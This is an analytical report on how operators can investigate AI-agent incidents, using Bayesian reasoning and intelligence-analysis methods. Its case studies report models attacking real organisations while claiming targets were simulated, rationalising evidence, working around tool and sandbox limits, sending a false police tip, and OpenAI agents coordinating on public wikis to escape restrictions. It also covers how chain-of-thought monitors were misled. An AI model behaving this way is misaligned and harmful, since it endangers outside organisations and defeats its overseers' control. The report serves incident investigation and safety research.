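| 90%, 9%, 1% | 57%, 14%, 29% | 11%, 5%, 84% |
| 81%, 9%, 10% | 15%, 4%, 81% | 1%, 1%, 98% |

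Few operators know which of these rows fits their fleet, because they have seen few confirmed cases of autonomous behaviour. An analyst should therefore try several priors and report whether the conclusion holds for all of them. Across these rows, the same evidence makes autonomous behaviour anything from slightly less likely than a bug to almost certain.

Broad categories can also hide which specific explanation the evidence supports. Suppose the 9% for attacks consists of 8.5% ordinary break-ins, which never coincide with the agent's tool calls, and 0.5% hijacked agents, which coincide with them 90% of the time. The average likelihood for all attacks is still 0.05, but after the timing match, the entire 14% for attacks comes from hijacked agents. Most of the evidence that favours autonomous behaviour over a bug favours a hijacked agent over a bug just as strongly.

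The analyst should therefore search what the agent read. Suppose such a search finds a matching instruction in 70% of hijackings and, by coincidence, in 1% of other cases. If it finds one after the timing match, the probability of an attack rises from 14% to 92%. If it finds none, the probability of an attack falls to 5%, while the probability of autonomous behaviour rises only from 29% to 32%. The search can therefore nearly rule out a hijacking, but it cannot distinguish the agent's choice from a bug. To do that, the analyst needs the commands themselves, which would show whether the model wrote the code that sent the traffic or ran a faulty program written by someone else.

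The formula also makes the probabilities of the listed explanations add up to 100%, even if the true cause is missing. If analysts list only a bug, a hijacked agent and autonomous behaviour, they give no probability to an employee mining for profit. They can add a category for unknown causes, but they will have to guess its likelihoods.

### A bug that looked like an attack

The Alibaba team first considered ordinary explanations and later identified the agent as the cause. Engineers at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, made the opposite error on 18 November 2025. According to the company's post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025), they first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a network with requests, but the cause was a faulty internal file.

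At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare began deploying a change to database permissions. A query that relied on the old permissions then started returning duplicate rows. Every five minutes, this query produced a file of the traits that Cloudflare's software uses to tell automated traffic from human visitors. The software normally read about 60 traits and could accept at most 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software that handled customers' traffic failed. The first customer errors appeared at 11:28.

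Several clues wrongly suggested an attack. Cloudflare's network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because the change was reaching the database gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had run the query. The company's status page also went down. Cloudflare hosts that page entirely on outside infrastructure, so some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both the page and the network, but the page's failure was a coincidence. Staff in the incident chat also worried that this was another in a recent series of very large attacks.

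A new file came out every five minutes, so if the file was causing the on-off pattern, changes between failure and recovery should have followed that interval. An attacker would have had no reason to keep to it. Recoveries should also have become rarer as the change spread, and the system did eventually settle into constant failure. From outside, ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service, saw errors that indicated a failure inside the servers rather than in the connections to them. This evidence only moderately favoured a bug, because a flood of requests can also make servers return errors.

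By 13:37, the engineers were confident that the file had triggered the outage. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files, tried an older version and saw the system recover, and by 14:30 they had deployed a good file everywhere. Restoring one component and watching the errors stop was far better evidence of the cause than the timing or the status page. The engineers took almost three hours to reach that test, though Cloudflare does not say how much of the delay came from suspecting an attack. Early measures included limiting accounts and redirecting traffic, neither of which could have repaired the file.

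The fault also produced misleading evidence for other companies. An older version of Cloudflare's system kept running but gave every request a score of zero, the score of an obvious bot. Customers who blocked bots by score would have seen many false positives. An analyst at one of them, with only that company's logs, could easily have concluded that a bot attack was under way.

### The method of competing hypotheses

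Cloudflare's engineers settled early on an explanation that later evidence contradicted. Intelligence agencies have tried to prevent this kind of error with a formal procedure called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the US Central Intelligence Agency developed. Analysts list every plausible explanation in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows, then rate how consistent each item is with each explanation. They remove evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, check whether the result depends on a few doubtful items, and note what future evidence would change it.

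The scoring rule counts only the negative ratings on a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. Hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B ranks higher because its total is −1 and A's is −2, even though four of the five items are rated highly consistent with A.

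Heuer's rule seems to borrow from the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a general law but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But Mandel and colleagues point out that a single piece of evidence can seldom refute an explanation of a particular event. For example, if the deployment log shows no change on the day of an anomaly, that counts against a bug, but somebody may have made a change without recording it.

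The method also has no step for including prior probabilities. In the invented example, the timing match is inconsistent with a bug and with most attacks but consistent with autonomous behaviour. An analyst using the method would therefore rank autonomous behaviour first after that one clue, although by Bayes' rule the probability of a bug is still 57%.

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just been trained in it. The analysts estimated the probability that a captured person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the person. The correct probabilities, calculated by Bayes' rule with the facts treated as independent, were 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%. The trained analysts' answers were off by 26 percentage points on average and the untrained analysts' by 21, a difference that could be due to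 chance. Answering 25% for every tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points.

Many answers were incoherent. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% among the trained analysts and 154% among the others. The trained analysts were much better at rating how useful each fact was, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the same analysts' written work. Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the 25 others, so the method seems to have distracted analysts from the base rates. The method is also hard to follow. Only five of the trained analysts relied solely on evidence inconsistent with the hypotheses, as it requires, and nine gave a final answer that did not fit their own analysis.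 The experiment therefore tested the method as recently trained analysts apply it, and experts may apply it differently.

Real evidence is less precise than the figures in that task. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports an experiment in which 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist, based on vague statements by informants of varying reliability. Those who used Heuer's method were no more consistent than those who did not. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which users of the method treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, the same error that turned 30% into 84% in the invented example. They did so even more when the overlap was obvious.

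No experiment has tested the method on AI incidents, but an operator has little reason to adopt its scoring rule. Listing several explanations early is still useful. Mandel and colleagues quote the UK handbook's instruction to ask how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. This instruction is also sound, because Bayes' rule uses those likelihoods.

Averaging several analysts' answers worked better than the method. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, so that 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This adjustment cut the average error by 35%. Adjusting and then averaging all 50 analysts cut it by 61%, to 9 percentage points. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. Averaging random answers also reduced their error, so part of the benefit didn't depend on the analysts' judgment,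 but averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from analysts. An operator could easily try this by having two or three analysts write down their probabilities separately before they discuss a case.

### Stating how sure the analyst is

A report that says an agent "may have" acted on its own could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance. Intelligence agencies in Britain and the United States therefore tie such words to probability ranges. The table compares the scale in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) with that in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules of the office that oversees US intelligence agencies.

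| UK term | UK range | Closest US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

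After the timing match in the invented example, a bug at 57% would be "likely" on both scales. Autonomous behaviour at 29% would be "unlikely", even though it had become 29 times more probable than it was before the match. An analyst should report that rise too, because readers may otherwise take "unlikely" to mean that the investigation found nothing.

Both governments also distinguish probability, which is how likely a statement is to be true, from confidence, which is how sound the basis for that estimate is. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. US rules forbid putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

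The distinction between likelihood and confidence has not worked well in practice. A paper written in 2019 and published by the National Intelligence University (2024), a US government institution, found that agencies disagreed about what should determine a confidence level and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also calls it nonsensical to say that an invasion is almost certain and then declare low confidence in that judgement. If the evidence is that weak, the analyst has no grounds for near-certainty.

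An analyst can often include such doubts in the probability itself. Suppose the analyst in the invented example thinks the timing match and the blocked tool are equally likely to be independent clues or nearly the same clue. Averaging the two sets of likelihoods for the blocked tool gives about 46% for a bug, 12% for an attack and 42% for autonomous behaviour. This is more informative than reporting 84% with low confidence. A confidence statement is still useful for what the calculation leaves out, such as missing records or an unchecked source.

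For ROME, two separate judgements are better than a single label. It is highly likely that the agent's own commands produced the traffic, because the alerts matched its tool calls over several runs and the team found the relevant steps in the logs. It is likely, at most, that no outsider planted the idea. Confidence in this second judgement is low because it rests on one team's account, which does not describe a search of everything the agent read.

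ODNI also requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and to name evidence that would change their judgement. Here, the main assumption is that the files and packages the agent used were harmless. The conclusion could change depending on which documents the agent opened before each episode, where the mining program came from, or which account the program was meant to pay.

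## Searching past records and rerunning models to confirm a cause

Analysts can test an explanation of a single incident in two further ways. For ROME, they could search old records for other runs with the same mining traffic and check whether those runs shared a model version, a document or a software package. They could also rerun the model in the same situation with one thing changed, such as replacing a suspect package with a clean copy, and see whether it still mined. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used both methods on its own incidents in 2026, and the results led it to revise the explanation it had first published.

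### Three incidents, then a fourth

The Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated network. The review began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its agents' role in the intrusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs. By 24 July, the reviewers had found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the real internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. These involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

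The July review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the review relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The incident in it dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed it, because the mistake was in choosing which records to search.

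Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from sources including its red team, reinforcement learning training, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and subagent logs. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

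### How precise the first filter can have been

The four incidents consisted of seven runs. If these were the only serious cases among the 9.2 million transcripts the first filter kept, its precision was about 1 in 1.3 million. Even if the second stage missed nine serious cases out of ten, the first filter's precision was only about 1 in 130,000. It had to be low because serious cases were so rare. Seven runs in 481 million is a base rate of 1 in 69 million, and by Bayes' rule, a filter that keeps 1.9% of the transcripts can raise that rate at most 52-fold.

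The figure depends on what counts as a real problem. The filter searched for internet access and may have done so well. Some of the transcripts it passed on may also contain milder misbehaviour that Anthropic did not count here.

A first filter can be this imprecise if the second stage is cheap enough. At a hypothetical ten cents a transcript, having a model read the 9.2 million transcripts that passed the filter would cost $920,000, compared with about $48 million for all 481 million. The second stage must be far more selective, because people have to check what it flags. If it wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, they would have about 9,200 to read. Anthropic does not report how many transcripts this stage flagged.

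Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the search, but a small one. A search that missed half of all serious incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. These four were also easier to find than most, since earlier searches had found them and all occurred in tests built by one outside partner. The first stage would also miss any misbehaviour that left no sign of internet access, such as an agent falsifying its own records.

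The search doesn't give a general rate of misbehaviour either. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The two rates differ so much mainly because most of the larger collection had nothing to do with hacking. To get a usable rate, an operator has to count only runs in which the same misbehaviour was possible.

An operator can normally search only its own records. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its own hacking tests. It then scanned about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

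### Changing one thing in a transcript

In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The test instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In their chains of thought, the models often described the real systems they found as belonging to the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

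If that explanation is right and the belief caused the attacks, evidence against the belief should reduce them. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means cutting a transcript off just before the harmful action and having the model continue from there many times. The researchers did this with the original transcript and with copies that each had one detail changed. They used another language model to measure how often the harmful action followed. The original transcript is an essential comparison because it shows how often the model would have acted anyway.

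The table gives results for three models. Mythos 5 released malicious software that reached 15 outside systems, Opus 4.7 attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and an internal research model broke into an outside system after its assigned target went offline. The researchers resampled the research model from the point where it had originally stopped its attack. The measures differ somewhat between models, so results are best compared within each model.

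| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating plainly that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system denying permission | 23% |
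| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | The real company's name replaced by an invented one | 100% |
| Research model | A statement in its reasoning that the system was real | 0% |

The signs of reality increased the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real, from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often. Its stated belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain what it did. The belief still had some influence, since a plain statement that the system was real stopped the original plan. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns. One reading that fits all of these results is that Mythos 5 went ahead as long as it could find any room for doubt.

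Opus 4.7's behaviour had a different cause. Its chain of thought already described the company as real, so further proof of this had little effect, but signs that the model lacked permission did change its behaviour. A remedy based only on the July explanation, such as making real systems easier to recognise, would have had little effect on this model.

Inserting a sentence can affect the result regardless of what the sentence means. When the researchers added a neutral sentence to the research model's reasoning, the model stopped in 14% of reruns instead of 5.5%. Without this comparison, an experimenter would have credited the whole effect of the sentence about reality to its meaning. Here the conclusion holds anyway because the effect was so large, at 100%.

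Another experiment tested how long an instruction keeps its effect by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 read before acting, it stopped in 90% of reruns. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own work came between the reminder and the action, and to 40% with three turns. The original run contained nearly 1,900 actions, so an instruction given only at the start may have little effect by the end.

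### Testing what a model says about its reasons

By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was considering two alignment failures as possible causes, as well as the faulty set-up, but it still listed several questions that reruns would have to answer. In September it identified these failures as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also withdrew part of its July account, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

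The configuration error still explains what made the incidents possible, while the reruns bear on why the models acted as they did.

Part of the evidence of bias came from a test in which Anthropic gave each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the signs of a real system, but its earlier actions and writing changed how it interpreted them. The comparison is slightly uneven because the copies had to judge whether each result was real and the original model did not. The original reasoning did not address the question in 27% of cases, but in the other 72% it treated the result as part of a simulation.

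Asking the model directly was less reliable. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question assured it that no operator would read the reply. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. At least some of these answers must be wrong, since they contradict each other. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

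Leading questions can also produce confessions. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to access the company's system. When the researchers then asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company, the model admitted every time that it had none. It may have known this all along, or the second question may have made it consider its permission for the first time. The original reasoning supports the second explanation, because Opus 4.7 questioned its permission in only 1.5% of reruns of key moments.

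Anthropic also used interpretability tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, one tool's output suggested that the model represented them as real. The output of these tools can include fabricated details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

A model's stated reason is still useful because it gives the analyst something to test. Opus 4.7's claim that the company was part of the exercise was fairly well supported by the reruns, since the attacks mostly stopped when the researchers made the lack of permission clear. The reruns gave much less support to Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. Both claims looked equally sincere in the transcripts, and only the reruns showed which was better supported.

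Anthropic had the same problem when it tested an existing monitor, a language model that reads transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the chain of thought was included and about 50% when it was removed. The model's repeated assertion that nothing was real had misled the monitor. With the research model, however, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it was doing. An operator could run such a monitor both with and without the chain of thought, but would then have to handle the false positives from both runs.

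This matters for plans, such as OpenAI's, to monitor agents by reading their reasoning. Such monitoring works well when the reasoning is as explicit as it was in the Hugging Face intrusion, but less well on a model whose reasoning has settled on a harmless interpretation.

### What a rate adds to a single transcript

In July, Anthropic noted that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. In reruns from the same point in the transcript, however, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original run was therefore unusual, which undermined Anthropic's suggestion.

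A model with a low rate of stopping might still have stopped eventually. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But whatever led the model to continue in one stretch may also lead it to continue in the next, and then it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Testers often repeat a task anyway, so they can estimate how often a behavior occurs without a new experiment. AISI ran the challenge behind its incident 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten runs. Of 19 such actions, 17 came from Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to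 35%. If AISI had run Mythos 5 only once, it would have had roughly a 79% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

For its September assessment, Anthropic recreated the hacking incidents in a simulation where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor simulated the environment, and the researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs. For two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, the rates were 33% and 31%.

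Chance could move each of these figures by six to eight percentage points in 150 runs. Mythos 5 is therefore clearly worse than the other two, but the difference between those two could be due to chance. On the same test, Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it knew to be real, scored 22%, and Sonnet 5 scored 12%. The choice of comparison therefore matters, because the newer models improved greatly on Mythos 5 but were not better than every earlier model.

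None of these percentages predicts how often a model would misbehave in ordinary work, because the auditor tried to bring out harmful behaviour and few ordinary tasks are impossible to complete within their rules. The figures are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

### Why a rerun may differ from the original

Models generate text partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge after a few steps. This is the easiest of the problems to solve, because analysts can repeat the runs.

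Reproducing the agent's environment is harder. A website it visited in April may have changed by August, and a rerun must not attack a real company again. So in Anthropic's longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the results of each tool call. If those results were less realistic than the originals, the model being tested had more reason to think it was in a simulation.

A rerun that starts partway through a transcript includes everything the model had already done. Mythos 5 might continue to behave badly because the transcript shows it already doing so, and the experiment would not reveal why the bad behavior started. The problem is greater when researchers give the transcript to a newer model, which has to continue another model's work. Anthropic replayed the key moments this way and found that Mythos 5.1 held back more often than the original models, but Anthropic put more trust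 in simulations that started from scratch.

The hardest problem is that a model may treat its situation as a test. In every simulated run where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, its reasoning treated either the whole environment (76% of those runs) or the people or organisations it encountered (24%) as fake. This was correct in the simulation but had been wrong in the original incident.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. The model may be more willing to attack if it thinks nobody can be hurt, which would make the measured rate too high, or it may behave better if it thinks somebody is grading its conduct, which would make the rate too low. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise an evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos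 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

One Anthropic result supports training as the cause. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took fewer severe actions than Mythos 5, even in runs where they had concluded that the environment was fake. But the comparison sorts runs by what the models wrote, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

AISI's researchers ran their own simulations of the British incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree. The researchers advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's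 reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a model that attacks whenever it can persuade itself that its targets are simulated will sometimes attack real ones.

### Changing the training

Reruns can also test whether a cause lies in a model's training. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The finished Mythos 5, which came from the same midpoint, averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. It still has not found a single root cause.

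In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed training tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. It then put this version and eight ordinary models into a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion. The version trained on flawed tasks attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, and the other models never did. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to such an attack, but not that this happened with OpenAI's agents, whose training Anthropic did not examine.

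The failure was partly in triage. Anthropic reported in its August post that its monitors had correctly flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use.

### What live monitoring missed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes lesser cases, some on websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted forms they should not have, reached data that required payment or a token, and got around limits on their own web tool. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the four earlier incidents and their effects minimal. They are consistent with the September search, which looked for and ruled out only further cases as severe as those four.

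In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but did not mention submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

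Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic told them 81 days after the tip was submitted. That period includes both the time Anthropic took to find the run and the time it took to tell anyone, so detection took at most 81 days.

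Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most, software reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If the sample were one transcript in ten, a single event such as the false tip would have a 90% chance of going unreviewed. The live monitor that Anthropic built in August might not have helped either. It checks for attempts to break out of a test environment or reach the internet unexpectedly, and this model was supposed to have internet access. Web agents also routinely fill in forms, so a count of the model's actions would have looked normal. To catch the false tip, a monitor would have had to compare its text with what the model could know about the case.

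Anthropic explains most of the October cases as "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip does not fit this well, since no restriction blocked the model. A gap in the instructions seems at least as important a cause. Rerunning the task with form submissions explicitly forbidden would be a simple way to check.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The old transcripts contain known cases that can help test a new monitor. In September, Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the earlier hacking incidents. The milder cases are a harder test, and the monitor would also have to avoid flagging the many runs in which an agent fills in a form for a good reason.

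## What outside investigators can learn from public records

Anthropic could search its own transcripts for further incidents. Outside researchers have neither an AI company's transcripts nor its network logs, so they must rely on the public traces that its agents leave on other people's websites. These traces seldom show who was responsible.

On 4 September 2026, researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen used public records to reveal an incident that OpenAI had not made public. They had found AI agents exchanging messages on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language wiki for programmers. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks.

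### Finding the wiki

After the Hugging Face intrusion, the researchers began looking for other agents on the public internet, with no alert pointing to DseWiki. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how they asked an AI model which kinds of website might let an agent leave text even if its operator had tried to restrict it to reading, and the answers included old wikis.

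Willison's timeline begins on 11 May, when agents made test edits on another wiki. They started posting on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up the posts on 2 June, but about 13,000 more edits followed in the week from 16 June. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July. Judging by the messages, the agents had limited time to look up facts on the web and were leaving one another answers.

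### Whose agents they were

The volume of edits alone was abnormal for this site. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* puts its earlier traffic at about 20 edits. Even if those 20 all came in one ordinary week, the week from 16 June had 650 times as many, or about one every 47 seconds, day and night. Only software posts at that rate, but that software could be a simple spam program rather than AI agents.

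The content of the messages is better evidence that AI agents wrote them. On 19 June, one account warned that a moderator seemed to be deleting pages in alphabetical order, and agents began saving copies under names that started with "ZZZ". A fixed script would not have worked that out. A person could have, but would be very unlikely to have written thousands of such messages in a week. The number of agents is less certain, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share a name.

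Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, and a model trained on another company's output may misidentify its maker. But a hoaxer would have had to keep posting for weeks on a site that almost nobody read, so the names are moderate evidence of a link. The fact that there are more than a thousand of them adds little, because one instruction or one copied habit could explain them all.

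Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but many other companies do too, so this barely narrows down who ran the agents. The agents' tasks were more informative. They resembled the questions that AI companies use to test and train models, and many agents were working on the same ones, as they would if a single operator had assigned them. This suggests that the operator was an AI developer, but it doesn't identify which one, because developers often use the same public tests.

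The strongest evidence the researchers had was a series of visits to the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, dates to 21 and 22 June. An outsider can't easily send requests from a company's addresses, so the visits are much harder to fake than a name. A visit by itself shows only interest, since an OpenAI employee might read any website. But nobody had yet written about agents on this obscure wiki, and the posts stopped within about a day of the visits. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's staff had traced their own agents there and shut them down.

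OpenAI confirmed after publication that the agents were its own. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company called the incident an instance of misalignment but did not say when it had found out. The European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act's reporting duties for the most advanced models, said it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but did not say when. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI's confirmation establishes who ran the agents but does not verify the researchers' counts or explain the visits.

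If the visitors were investigating, somebody at OpenAI knew by 22 June that its agents were cooperating through a public message board. Five days later, the company's on-call responders found agents using the package server in the same way and let the test continue. METR's investigation covered the period from 26 June, so it left out the wiki. Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face intrusion would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. This is hard to judge, since an internal warning to the responders might have worked just as well.

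### Searching for more of the same

Other people soon used the published data to look for more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the data to an AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. Within hours of the report's release, Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites the report had not mentioned. A group of volunteers later counted at least 14 websites with likely agent activity, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most had only a few posts, and the volunteers could not link most of them to any company.

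Some of these finds extended the original account, adding activity from before and after the period it covered. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents traded more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Kenneth DeGraff, another researcher, found that agents had used other people's exposed access keys to retrieve data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The data was public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not broken into a private FBI database.

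A search for known names and phrases mostly finds agents that behave like those already found. It will miss an agent that picks an ordinary name and leaves no messages. Even on DseWiki, a search for names that mention OpenAI would have missed about half the accounts.

The method also makes it hard to estimate how many sites remain undiscovered. Suppose one search finds 20 sites and an independent search finds 15, including 10 that the first search also found. The first search appears to have found about two-thirds of all the sites, so the total should be about 30. But if the second search uses names and phrases from the first, it will favour the same kinds of site, making the overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low.

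Fake posts appeared after the first report, when anyone could copy the agents' names and style. An agent that read the report during a web search might also copy them. A matching post from before 4 September is therefore much better evidence than a later one, provided its date comes from the website's records or an archive rather than from the post itself.

### A link scanner's public results

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, studied traces that AI agents had left on urlquery.net, a security service that opens links in a browser and records what happens. People normally use such services to check suspicious pages without visiting them. Agents with restricted web access had used urlquery to reach pages they could not open themselves. Their requests became public because urlquery publishes scan reports.

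In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) released about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents. They looked for signs that someone was using the scanner to answer a narrow research question, which is an unusual use of a tool for finding malicious pages. They graded the evidence as higher or moderate confidence.

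Two cases show what made Cable and colleagues more or less confident that an AI agent was responsible. On 6 March, a series of requests sought Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The first requests were for the data itself, later ones went through a service that converts web pages into text, and the last used the scanner in a far more elaborate way. This looks like an agent trying a new approach after each failure. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used the same elaborate technique. In November 2025, bursts of scans had sought old theme-park figures and Thai government data by simpler means. Cable and colleagues considered these scans weaker evidence because an ordinary program could have sent them, though some were aimed at sources that agents used later.

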